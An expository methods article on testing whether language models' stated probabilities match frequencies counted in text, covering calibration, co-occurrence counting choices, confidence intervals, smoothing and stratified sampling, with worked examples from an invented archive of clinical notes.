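# Testing Language Models' Stated Probabilities Against Frequencies Counted in Text

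## What is compared: stated probabilities, counted frequencies and calibration

Some tests compare the probabilities a language model states with frequencies counted in text or other data. For example, a tester might ask a model what share of the case notes that mention one condition also mention a second. The model will usually answer with a number, and anyone who has the notes can check it by counting. Such tests cover probabilistic knowledge, which ordinary quizzes miss. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from factual knowledge. The capital of England is a fact, while the sex of a computer science graduate in the United States has a distribution and no single answer. They point out that much of the evaluation of language models has dealt with facts.

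Take an invented archive of 10,000 case notes. Condition A appears in 400 of them, target B in 900, and both appear in 60.

| | B mentioned | B not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentioned | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| A not mentioned | 840 | 8,760 | 9,600 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the share of notes mentioning A that also mention B. Here it is 60/400 = 0.15, where 60 is the co-occurrence count and 400 is the support. This is the reference frequency for the item, meaning this pair of a condition and a target. The reverse probability, P(A|B), is 60/900 ≈ 0.067, because it divides the same 60 notes by the 900 that mention B. The base rate of B, its frequency regardless of A, is 900/10,000 = 0.09. B is therefore more common in notes that mention A than in the whole archive, though most notes that mention A don't mention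 B.

Suppose a model, asked for P(B|A), answers 0.40. It is wrong by 0.25. An answer of 0.09 would miss by only 0.06, but it would be the answer to a question that left A out, and 0.067 would be the right answer to the reverse question. (The 0.15 has some uncertainty of its own, since it rests on 400 notes.)

### Stated probability and token probability

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes how training produces these probabilities. Developers first fit the model to a very large sample of text, so that it learns how often one word follows others there. Then they tune it on instructions paired with helpful responses, and commonly also with a reward for responses that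 people prefer.

A token probability is a number the model computes internally for a possible next token. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, define it as the token's chance of being selected, given the tokens before it. These chances sum to one over all possible tokens. A stated probability is part of the answer's text, such as "0.15" or "15%". Those characters have token probabilities too. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to writing "15" after "The probability in per cent is". The token probability is then 0.6, and the stated probability is 15 per cent.

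Plečko and colleagues prompt a model for the same probability in two ways. One prompt asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to A and 0.03 to B, with the rest spread over other tokens, its implied probability of "yes" is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25 per cent. The other prompt asks for the probability directly and offers ranges such as 0 to 5 per cent. They take the midpoint of the range that the model favours, which need not match the result from the first prompt.

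The probability a model states for an outcome is often far from the probability with which it produces that outcome. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both models returned heads every time, with a token probability close to 1.0, even when the prompt specified a fair coin, though both could give the correct odds for such scenarios in follow-up conversations. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to produce A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It produced A in all 200 calls, but wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. The gap was largest in *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), where a small model put a token probability of 0.678 on heads for a coin that the prompt described as landing heads with probability 0.005.

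In those last two experiments the right distribution was in the prompt, so describing it took little more than copying. They show that the two numbers differ, but they don't test whether a stated probability is accurate when the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. Another experiment by Jang and colleagues comes closer. They took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and tried to recover the real distribution of answers without giving it to the model. Pooling the replies of 100 simulated respondents gave an average error of 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Asking once for the whole distribution gave an error of 0.22, which is much better but still far from a match.

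Wagner and Abend argue that a token probability near 1 is not necessarily a malfunction. Someone guessing the tosses of a coin that favours heads does best by guessing heads every time. Likewise, in the archive, a model asked whether a particular note with condition A also mentions B does best to answer "no", which is right for 85 per cent of such notes. If tuning has taught the model to give the best single reply, it may put nearly all its probability on "no". Its token probability for "yes" is then close to 0 and useless as an estimate of 0.15. Consistent with this account, Jang and colleagues found that the average distance from the requested distribution in three model families rose from about 0.20 before instruction tuning to between 0.34 and 0.54 after it.

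Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to report it. They concede that these reports are often poorly calibrated. Their argument is about which number to ask for, and whether that number is accurate still has to be tested.

Token probabilities also depend on wording, because they attach to strings and several strings can mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which a model might assign 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". If the prompt is reworded with the same information, the model might assign 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. That total is still a probability of phrases, and Dixon holds that it becomes an estimate about the patient only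 after someone has calibrated it against cases with known probabilities.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated on a set of items if its stated probabilities agree with the reference frequencies on average. More precisely, for every stated probability p, the items given that probability must have a mean reference frequency of p.

Calibration is a property of groups, so a model can be calibrated on a set of items and wrong about every one of them. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.15 for two items whose reference frequencies are 0.05 and 0.25. The mean of those frequencies is 0.15, so the model is calibrated on the pair but wrong by 0.10 on each item. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the extreme case of a score that assigns the population average to everybody. It is calibrated by definition but does not distinguish between people.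 Similarly, a model that gave every item the mean reference frequency of the whole test set would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would carry no information about which conditions go with which targets. A tester therefore also has to look at the error on individual items.

Cruz and colleagues' definition applies to individuals with a yes-or-no outcome and requires that, among all people with a risk score of r, a fraction r have the outcome. The version for counted frequencies is equivalent. Suppose we pick a random item for which the model stated p, then a random note that mentions the item's condition. The chance that the note also mentions the target is the item's reference frequency, and averaging this chance over the items gives the mean reference frequency.

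The more common test of calibration in language models concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is right. For example, a model names the capital of Australia and states a confidence of 0.8, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The model is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Researchers take the confidence either from the model's words or from its token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree about which of the two is better, and shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

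The two tests use the same word and much of the same arithmetic, but they differ in what a perfect model would do. The capital of Australia is settled, so a model with complete knowledge would state 1.0, and any lower figure is a measure of its ignorance. For the item in the archive, a model with complete knowledge would state 0.15, and reading the notes more carefully would never push that figure towards 0 or 1. Cruz and colleagues argue that benchmarks with an answer key cannot reveal whether a model can express a real 15 per cent chance, because an accurate model has to be highly confident throughout to count as calibrated on them.

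A model can be more or less sure of a stated probability such as 0.15. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asks for both an estimate and the model's uncertainty about it. Its questions concern statistics such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood, and the model must reply with a probability distribution over the possible values. The centre of the distribution is the estimate, and the width shows the uncertainty. A plain frequency test compares only the estimate with the count. It also does not show whether the model uses the number in its later decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats that question as separate from accuracy and calibration, since a model might report one probability and act as if it held another.

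### What the reference frequency stands for

The count of 60 notes in 400 describes one archive. Testers often want it to represent more than that archive, and it might mean any of three things.

It may simply describe the corpus at hand. *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV* (2025) is a real counterpart of the invented archive: it takes clinical concepts from a standard medical vocabulary and counts two of them as co-occurring if they appear in the same hospital note. (The study turns its counts into a measure of association that comes out the same for A with B as for B with A. Such a measure cannot stand in for P(B|A), which here is more than twice P(A|B).)

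The tester may instead care about the text on which the model was trained, perhaps to find out whether the model has absorbed its frequencies. *Counting Clues* (2025) counts how often a diagnosis and a symptom occur together in Dolma or RedPajama, two very large collections of training text. It divides this count by the number of occurrences of the diagnosis to estimate the probability of the symptom given the diagnosis. This is only possible where the training text is open to search, and for most commercial models it isn't.

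The last possibility is to use frequencies in the world, such as how many people with A have B, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Plečko and colleagues take their reference values from ten large American datasets, including health surveys that weight each respondent by the number of people they represent. Text is a doubtful substitute for such data because writers leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to associate bananas with green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

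A tester must say which of these is meant, since the same answer can be badly wrong under one meaning and nearly right under another. Suppose B accompanies A in 15 per cent of the notes, 30 per cent of the relevant training documents and 38 per cent of actual patients (all three figures are invented). The model's answer of 0.40 is then wrong by 0.25, 0.10 or 0.02, respectively. Someone who asks "How likely is a patient with A to have B?" and grades the reply against the notes will record an error of 0.25, but 0.23 of that is the difference between the frequency among patients and the frequency in the notes.

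The prompt also needs to specify the population. Cruz and colleagues observe that a risk score cannot in general be calibrated to different populations at once, so they begin their prompts by stating that the data come from a survey of US residents in 2018. For the archive, a fair tester would describe the notes (what kind of hospital, which patients, which years) and ask what share of those that mention A also mention B. The model has presumably never seen the archive, so without that description it could only guess which population the tester means.

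### Who needs such estimates

In one of Plečko and colleagues' examples, a 45-year-old woman asks a model for the baseline probability that she has diabetes. She has persistent fatigue, doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29. She wants a real-world frequency, and she has no way to check the answer.

Software also uses such numbers, in larger quantities. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, built a diagnostic system in which a language model handles only the conversation, while the inference uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule requires the probability of each symptom or other feature given each disease. Where records exist, these probabilities come from counting co-occurrences, in one case over about a million synthetic patients. Where there are no records, the system's builders ask a language model once and store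 the answers in a table. Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, had some clinical notes but took their numerical estimates from a language model instead of counting in the notes, because, they said, the collection was small and never meant to yield population-level frequencies. The practice extends beyond medicine. Nafar and Venable (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked models for the conditional probabilities in eighty published networks of linked events, from healthcare to finance.

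Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, complain that many reasoning systems hand this step to a language model without sufficient scrutiny. The archive gives an idea of what that can cost. Let A be a disease and B a symptom, and let a diagnostic program ask how likely A is once B has turned up. Bayes' rule gives

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / [P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)].

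From the table, P(A) is 0.04 and P(B|not A) is 840/9,600 = 0.0875. With the counted value of 0.15 for P(B|A), P(A|B) is 0.006/0.090 = 0.067, as before. Replacing only the counted value with the model's 0.40 gives 0.016/0.100 = 0.16, which raises the probability of the disease from about one in fifteen to about one in six. This change comes from a single symptom, and a working system would multiply in another such number for each further symptom it asked about.

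## From co-occurrence counts to reference frequencies

To get a figure such as 60 in 400, a tester has to choose a unit of text, find the mentions of each concept, count them, drop pairs of concepts with too little data, and calculate an interval for each remaining frequency. Each step can change the reference frequency, sometimes by more than the model's error.

### The unit of text

In the invented archive, A and B co-occurred if both appeared anywhere in the same note. *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV* uses the same rule. MIMIC-IV is a public database of de-identified hospital records, with more than 400,000 notes written between 2008 and 2019. The researchers listed every unordered pair of different concepts in a note once, however often the note repeated them. They assumed two concepts in the same note may be related, either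 directly (a symptom and its diagnosis) or because the patient happens to have both.

A discharge summary covers a whole stay and may list a dozen unrelated problems, while a radiology report covers one scan, yet each counts as one note. Notes are also unevenly spread over time. When the researchers divided each hospital stay at the 70 per cent mark, nearly seven times as many notes fell in the last part as in the first, so frequencies from the pooled notes mostly describe the end of a stay. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) used the hospital visit as their unit instead. They worked from billing-style codes and merged all the diagnoses, drugs and procedures of a visit into one set without repeats, so each visit counts equally however many notes it has.

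Smaller units usually give smaller frequencies. Suppose the 400 notes contain 650 sentences that mention A, and 26 of these also mention B. The frequency by sentence is 26/650 = 0.04. If A occurs 700 times in all and B appears within 50 words of 63 of those occurrences, the frequency by occurrence is 63/700 = 0.09. The figures 0.15, 0.04 and 0.09 are all correct, but each is for a different unit, so the prompt must specify the unit that the tester counted.

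Two terms can appear in the same document by accident, which is a reason to count co-occurrences within a narrower unit of text. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched web text for pairs such as "vaccines" and "autism" and very often found that the two words on a page were unrelated. They therefore kept only documents in which the words appeared within 200 characters of each other. Such a rule misses real connections between distant passages, such as a diagnosis at the top of a note and a symptom at the bottom.

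Some windows also give more weight to close neighbours. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a 16-word window in which a pair of words at distance d adds 16/d to the count, so adjacent words add 16 and words at the edge add 1. The total is therefore not a number of text units. Dividing the count for A and B by the total for A gives B's share of all the weighted neighbours of A, and these shares must sum to one over all possible B. Among notes that mention A, the shares that also mention each B can sum to more than one, because a note can mention many things. A tester who wants P(B|A) as a share of the archive's notes can't take it from a table of weighted windows.

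Co-occurrences can also be counted by grammatical relation. Futrell (2022), in *Estimating word co-occurrence probabilities from pretrained static embeddings using a log-bilinear model*, counted adjectives with the nouns they modify. He points out that the word directly before a noun is often not an adjective, so a window would count the wrong pairs.

### Finding the mentions

A search for "myocardial infarction" misses "heart attack". If the search misses a synonym of the target B, the reference frequency comes out too low. For example, if the search finds B in 60 of 400 notes but another 20 use a different name for it, the search gives 60/400 = 0.15 when the right figure is 80/400 = 0.20. Missing a synonym of the condition A can move the figure either way, because it changes which notes are in the denominator, and doctors who abbreviate A may see different patients from those who write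 it out.

Abbreviations cause the opposite problem because they match too much. In a set of clinical snippets that Jia and colleagues used, "PT" stood for physical therapy 452 times, for prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) 22 times and for posterior tibial 21 times. Counting every "PT" as prothrombin time would be wrong about 95 per cent of the time. In web text, an abbreviation may not be medical at all, as when "CA" means California rather than cancer.

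Jia and colleagues dealt with this by sampling. They wanted to know how many documents in a training corpus could have taught a model that a given abbreviation has a given meaning. For each pair they

1. counted the documents that contain both the abbreviation and its expansion;
2. drew a sample of up to 500 of these and asked GPT-4o whether the abbreviation really had the intended meaning in each;
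3. multiplied the total count by the share of the sample that passed.

If 10,000 documents contain both "CA" and "cancer" and 150 of 500 sampled documents use "CA" for cancer, the estimate is 3,000. A document may also use an abbreviation in its medical sense without ever spelling it out, as when a note has "fx" throughout and never "fracture". They therefore made a second estimate from a sample of all documents containing the abbreviation, and for one of their two datasets took the larger of the two. For the other, which has many short abbreviations like "AB" and "AC", the second estimate was often zero and they dropped it. (A share of zero in 500 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.8 per cent. For an abbreviation that occurs in ten million documents, this could still be 76,000 documents.)

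They then compared the counts with the accuracy of four open models at expanding the abbreviations. The rank correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 for the corrected counts and from 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw ones. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that the corrected counts better predict what models know, but not how close those counts are to the true numbers. Still, the improvement appeared for all four models and all three corpora.

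For a conditional probability, the tester has to correct the denominator as well as the co-occurrence count. Suppose the 400 notes were found through an abbreviation that means A in only 320 of them, and 54 of these 320 mention B. The reference frequency is 54/320 = 0.17. Correcting only the co-occurrence count would give 54/400 = 0.135, which is further from 0.17 than the uncorrected 0.15.

Negation also distorts the counts. Doctors record what they looked for and didn't find, so a note that says "no fever" contains the word "fever". If 15 of the 60 notes mention B only to rule it out, the share of notes that report B as present is 45/400 = 0.11. The denominator should also exclude notes that rule out A. Similarly, web documents may mention a claim only to reject it. Jia and colleagues sampled documents on vaccines and autism from Dolma, and of those that took a side, only 31 per cent supported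 a link. A plain count includes the other 69 per cent in the same total.

Whether to exclude negated mentions depends on the question. Taken literally, "What share of these notes mention fever?" includes notes that say "no fever", though a model may well answer as if asked how many patients had a fever. The SNOMED CT researchers describe no step for removing negated mentions, so their counts are best read as counts of topics that came up, whether affirmed or negated. *Counting Clues* also warns that a co-occurrence may be missing only because the writer used a synonym or put the second term outside the search window.

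### Occurrences, documents and copies

Scanning trillions of words for every item is impractical, so testers who work with training corpora use a prebuilt index. A well-known one is the search engine from *Infini-gram* (2024), which covers up to five trillion tokens. It counts how many times a string occurs. For "University of Washington" in the RedPajama corpus, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page gives 2,349,754 occurrences. The number of documents that contain the phrase must be smaller, since many will repeat it.

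The difference matters because documents about A tend to repeat it. Suppose each of the 60 notes with both terms mentions A five times, and each of the other 340 notes mentions it twice. A then occurs 300 + 680 = 980 times, and 300 of those occurrences are in notes that also mention B. The frequency by occurrence is 300/980 = 0.31, about twice the frequency by note, which is 60/400 = 0.15.

To get document counts from such an index, the tester has to retrieve the matches and remove repeated documents. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a more compact index that also has separate queries for counting a string and retrieving documents. Each match in that index is one appearance of the string.

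By default, an infini-gram search for two terms joined by AND finds them only if they are at most 100 tokens apart, though the user can raise this limit to 1,000. The average document in the five-trillion-token corpus has 857 tokens, so the default setting misses many pairs that share a document. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random subset of 50,000 documents and estimates the count. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil". The user can raise this limit too, and the engine marks such counts as approximate, so a tester can see which zeros may be wrong. Another query returns a "probability", but this is the share of a phrase's occurrences that a given token directly follows, such as "processing" after "natural language", and not P(B|A) in a set of documents.

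Copies distort even a correct document count. Jia and colleagues report a "shockingly large fraction" of low-quality and duplicated documents in their samples, and suggest that counting unique occurrences might track model performance better. Hospital notes also contain copied text, because clinicians often paste the previous day's text into a new note. If 20 of the 60 notes belong to one patient and repeat one passage, keeping a single copy leaves 41 notes out of 381, and the frequency falls from 0.15 to 0.11. Whether to remove copies depends on what the reference frequency stands for. Someone studying patients should remove them, but someone studying what a model saw in training perhaps shouldn't, as long as the developers left the copies in.

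### Intervals and smoothing

With x for the co-occurrence count and n for the support, the relative frequency is

p̂ = x/n.

If the question is only about these 10,000 notes and the count is right, 60/400 is exact and needs no interval. An interval is needed when the notes are used as a sample of a wider set, such as all notes from hospitals of this kind. This is the usual case, because a model that has never had access to the archive can only estimate the frequency for notes of this kind.

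The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly when counts are small. For 3 notes out of 20 it runs from −0.006 to 0.306, and a probability can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. For 60 of 400, the centre is (0.15 + 0.0048)/1.0096 = 0.153 and the half-width is 0.035, so the interval runs from 0.118 to 0.188. For 3 of 20, which is also 0.15, it runs from 0.052 to 0.360. If a model answers 0.30, the larger sample shows that it is wrong, but the smaller one doesn't. A test that treats both items alike will book an error of 0.15 for each, and part of this may be noise in the reference, for which an error score has to allow.

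The formula assumes that the notes are independent. If the 400 notes come from 100 patients with four nearly identical notes each, the tester has closer to 15 cases in 100, and the interval widens to between 0.093 and 0.233. The tester can get a more accurate width by counting one note per patient, or by resampling whole patients to see how much the figure varies.

Smoothing changes the estimate itself, by adding invented observations to the real ones. Additive smoothing uses

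(x + α)/(n + Kα),

where α is a small constant and K is the number of possible outcomes. For a note that mentions A there are two outcomes, B mentioned or not, so K = 2. In a model of the next word, exactly one of many words must follow, and K is the size of the vocabulary. The choice has a large effect. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues set K to the number of distinct medical codes, which is 1,266 in one of their two datasets. With α = 1, this would turn 60 of 400 into 61/1,666 = 0.037, while K = 2 gives 61/402 = 0.152. They used the smoothed values as one of several signals for filtering pairs, where the shrinkage may do little harm, but such a value would be useless as a reference frequency.

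A beta-binomial estimate lets the tester choose what to shrink towards. It assumes that the true probabilities of the items follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that each count is a binomial draw given its probability. The estimate for an item is then

(x + a)/(n + a + b).

Using a Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to having already seen a + b notes, a of them with the target. The tester can choose a and b by fitting the prior to the counts of many items at once, or from the base rate of B. For example, a base rate of 0.09 and a weight of 20 notes give a = 1.8 and b = 18.2. Setting a = b = 1 gives the same estimates as additive smoothing with α = 1 and K = 2.

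| Count | Relative frequency | 95% Wilson interval | Additive smoothing (α = 1, K = 2) | Beta-binomial (a = 1.8, b = 18.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 400 | 0.150 | 0.118 to 0.188 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| 3 of 20 | 0.150 | 0.052 to 0.360 | 0.182 | 0.120 |
| 0 of 400 | 0 | 0 to 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.161 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The choice between the relative frequency and a smoothed estimate hardly matters with 400 notes, but it does with 20. Shrinking the estimate towards the base rate of B favours a model that ignores A and simply answers with that base rate, because it moves the reference closer to the model's answer. The relative frequency with its interval is therefore safer for grading. The smoothed value is useful mainly where a zero would break a formula, such as a logarithm.

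### Zero counts and sparse data

A count of zero may mean that two things never go together, or only that the corpus is too small to include a case where they do. Researchers at IBM found in the early 1990s that, even with a collection of almost 366 million words of English, 14.7 per cent of the three-word sequences in any new text would be missing from the collection. A language model that gave every missing sequence a probability of zero would therefore be wrong about roughly one in seven of the sequences in a new text, even though each of them is rare.

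The standard remedy at the time was back-off, due to Slava Katz. It lowers the estimates for pairs that do occur and shares out the freed probability among the pairs that don't, in proportion to how common the second word is. Dagan, Pereira and Lee (1994), in *Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, objected that this ignores the first word: a frequent word gets a high estimate after anything. They proposed to borrow from words that behave alike. For an unseen pair, the estimate is a weighted average over the words w′ most similar to the first word w₁:

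P(w₂|w₁) = Σ W(w₁, w′) P(w₂|w′) / Σ W(w₁, w′).

The weight W is smaller when the distributions of words that follow w₁ and w′ differ more. Suppose a rare disease appears in 20 notes, none of which mentions fever. Fever appears in 10 per cent of the notes for one similar disease and 16 per cent for another. The first is more similar to the rare disease and gets twice the weight of the second. The estimated frequency of fever for the rare disease is then (2 × 0.10 + 0.16)/3 = 0.12, which is within the Wilson interval for 0 of 20.

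They tested the method on *Wall Street Journal* text, with counts from 40.5 million words. The best version mixed the similarity estimate with the plain frequency of the second word, at weights of 0.85 and 0.15. On unseen pairs it lowered perplexity, a measure of how many alternatives the model is in effect choosing between, by 20 per cent. Unseen pairs made up 10.6 per cent of the test text, so the overall gain was 2.4 per cent. A fuller paper by Dagan, Lee and Pereira, *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, added a harder task, in which the program had to decide which of two equally common verbs went with a noun it had never seen with either. Back-off did no better than chance, and the similarity methods did almost 40 per cent better than that.

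Later work drew on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. Futrell trained a small model on the embeddings of both words in a pair, and it predicted held-out pairs better than two smoothing methods did in Arabic, English, Korean and Spanish. Other researchers still use simpler counts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) estimated the probabilities of word sequences from infini-gram counts with a form of back-off.

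These methods are good at predicting text, but the frequencies they produce are doubtful as reference values. An estimate borrowed from similar words is itself a model's output, and language models presumably fill gaps in much the same way. If both base their estimates for a rare disease on similar diseases, they will agree even when the rare disease differs from the others. A tester who has a count of 0 of 20 is better off recording the interval from 0 to 0.161 and noting that the item can only detect an error when a model's answer is well above 0.161.

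### Minimum support

Most testers drop items with too little data. For a frequency near 0.15, an interval of about ±0.05 requires roughly 200 notes that mention A, and ±0.02 requires about 1,200. The threshold should apply to this number, the support, rather than to the co-occurrence count, because a minimum co-occurrence count tends to select items whose counts are high by chance. If pairs with a true probability of 0.15 and a support of 20 must have at least five co-occurrences, only about 17 per cent of them would pass, all with a reference frequency of 0.25 or more. A model that gave the true probability would appear to underestimate every pair that passed.

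Filters on the strength of association have a similar effect. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues discard pairs that have low support, a weak association or a chi-square result of p > 0.05. In the archive, a count of 60 of 400 passes that test easily against a base rate of 0.09, while 3 of 20 fails, with p at about 0.35. These filters suit their purpose of finding related concepts, but in a test of probabilities they remove the pairs in which A makes no difference to B. Those pairs are needed to detect a model that gives probabilities as if everything were related.

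Yet very small counts can't simply stay in, least of all when the score is a measure of association. The SNOMED CT study uses normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = log[P(A,B)/(P(A)P(B))] / −log P(A,B),

which is 0 for independent concepts and 1 for concepts that only ever appear together. It is about 0.10 for the pair in the archive. The researchers separated pairs found in fewer than 5 notes from pairs found in more than 15. Most of the rare pairs scored near zero, but some scored high, and the researchers suggest that these may be real associations that doctors seldom write down. Some may be. But two concepts that each occur in a single note, and happen to share it, score a perfect 1, so a high score from one or two notes is no evidence of anything.

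A threshold mostly excludes rare conditions, which are the ones models probably perform worst on. Jia and colleagues found that models did better on abbreviations that were more frequent in the training text. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes they searched, but they estimated only 12 relevant documents in Dolma. A minimum of 100 documents in Dolma would remove this everyday ward term, which all but one of the models they tested got wrong. A test restricted to well-supported items is therefore likely to overstate how well a model does on the rest. Testers can limit this problem by reporting how many items each threshold removed and by scoring the low-support items separately, with their wide intervals.

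## Choosing the pairs and covering the probability range

A corpus contains far more pairs than anyone can ask a model about. *Columbia Open Health Data* (Ta, Dumontier and colleagues, 2018) gives counts for 36,578 conditions, drugs, procedures and other concepts in the records of 5.4 million patients of a New York hospital system. These concepts form about 669 million possible pairs, and the obvious way to choose among them is at random.

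Drawing pairs at random makes a poor test because most conditional probabilities are close to zero. If A and B are unrelated, P(B|A) equals the base rate of B, and most base rates are tiny. The average condition in the New York data appears in the records of 0.06 per cent of patients. Only about 5 per cent of the possible pairs occur together in more than ten patients.

Suppose a random draw of 1,000 pairs contains 950 with a frequency of 0.002, 40 with 0.05 and 10 with 0.30. A program that always answers 0.01 has an average error of 0.012. A model that gets the 50 larger frequencies exactly right but answers 0.02 for all the others has a larger average error, 0.017. If the three groups are given equal weight, the program's average error is 0.113 and the model's is 0.006.

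### Strata and weights

To make the groups count equally, the tester sorts the pairs into strata by reference frequency and draws a similar number of items from each. Ten strata of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) suit a test of whether a model can tell 0.3 from 0.7. They are too coarse for rare events, since 0.0005 and 0.09 fall into the same stratum although one is 180 times the other. Logarithmic strata, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1, separate such frequencies, but the lower strata require a lot of text. At a frequency of 0.001, a condition with 400 notes will have 0.4 co-occurrences on average, and one with 10,000 notes will have ten.

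Published tables of counts often can't be used to test low probabilities because they leave out rare pairs. In *Building the graph of medicine from millions of clinical narratives*, Finlayson, LePendu and Shah (2014) counted pairs of terms in notes from Stanford's hospitals and removed every count of 100 or fewer. For a condition with 1,000 patients, their table therefore includes only pairs with frequencies above 0.10. A missing pair could have any frequency from 0 to 0.10, so a tester can't enter it as zero.

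The example below uses logarithmic strata up to 0.1 and wider ones above that. All the figures are invented.

| Reference frequency | Pairs in corpus | Items drawn | Pairs per item | Model's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 70,000 | 100 | 700 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 22,000 | 100 | 220 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 7,000 | 100 | 70 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9 | 0.120 |
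| 0.5 to 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.200 |

The plain average over the 500 items is 0.073. This describes the test set, in which the rarest kind of pair has the same share as the commonest. To describe the whole corpus, the tester weights each item by the number of pairs it represents, which gives 0.008. The general formula, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

(1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of pairs in the corpus, eᵢ the error on item i, and πᵢ the probability that the draw would include that item (100/70,000 in the top row). Both averages are legitimate, but a tester who reports only one of them should say which it is.

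Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, used the same estimator to measure the accuracy of image classifiers with fewer labels. They wanted one precise overall figure, so they recommend drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size, or more heavily from strata where errors vary most. Proportional drawing would not cover the probability range here, because the top stratum would get only half an item out of 500.

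The tester can calculate the weights only if each pair's chance of selection is known, which rules out picking pairs because they look interesting. Without weights, estimates can be biased, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They took a dataset in which users had rated every response from several chatbots, sampled the rejected responses at about twice the rate of the rest, and estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The estimates had a moderate error that did not shrink as the sample grew. The 95 per cent intervals did shrink, and they missed the true average far more than 5 per cent of the time.

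Measuring calibration also requires the weights. Suppose a model states 0.10 for 1,260 pairs with a frequency of 0.05 and for 315 pairs with a frequency of 0.30. The mean frequency is 0.10, so the model is calibrated on them. At the rates in the table, the sample will include about 18 of the 1,260 pairs and 35 of the 315, with a mean frequency of 0.215. Without weights, the model's 0.10 would appear to be less than half the correct probability, entirely because of the sampling.

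### Selecting on noise

So far, we have assigned pairs to strata as if their reference frequencies were exact. Suppose 10,000 pairs each have a true probability of 0.02 and a support of 50. The expected number of co-occurrences per pair is one, but by the binomial formula about 32 of the pairs will have five or more, and so a frequency of at least 0.10. If the stratum they enter also contains 68 pairs that belong there, almost a third of its pairs will be misplaced. A model that states the correct 0.02 for those 32 will appear to be at least 0.08 too low on each.

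The same thing happens at the bottom. About 3,640 of the 10,000 pairs have no co-occurrences, so the correct answer of 0.02 looks too high for them. So a perfect model would seem to overestimate rare pairs and underestimate common ones, and a tester could easily mistake this pattern for a property of the model.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the largest estimate tends to be too high, especially when it had many close competitors. Ta and colleagues' ranking of drugs by the share of users with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is an extreme example. All of the top ten drugs had fewer than 60 users, and six had shares above 100 per cent, such as 15 patients out of 11. This was possible because the team had replaced each count with a random draw around it to protect privacy. Several of the drugs do treat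 atrial fibrillation, so their true shares are probably high, but the order of the top ten is largely due to chance.

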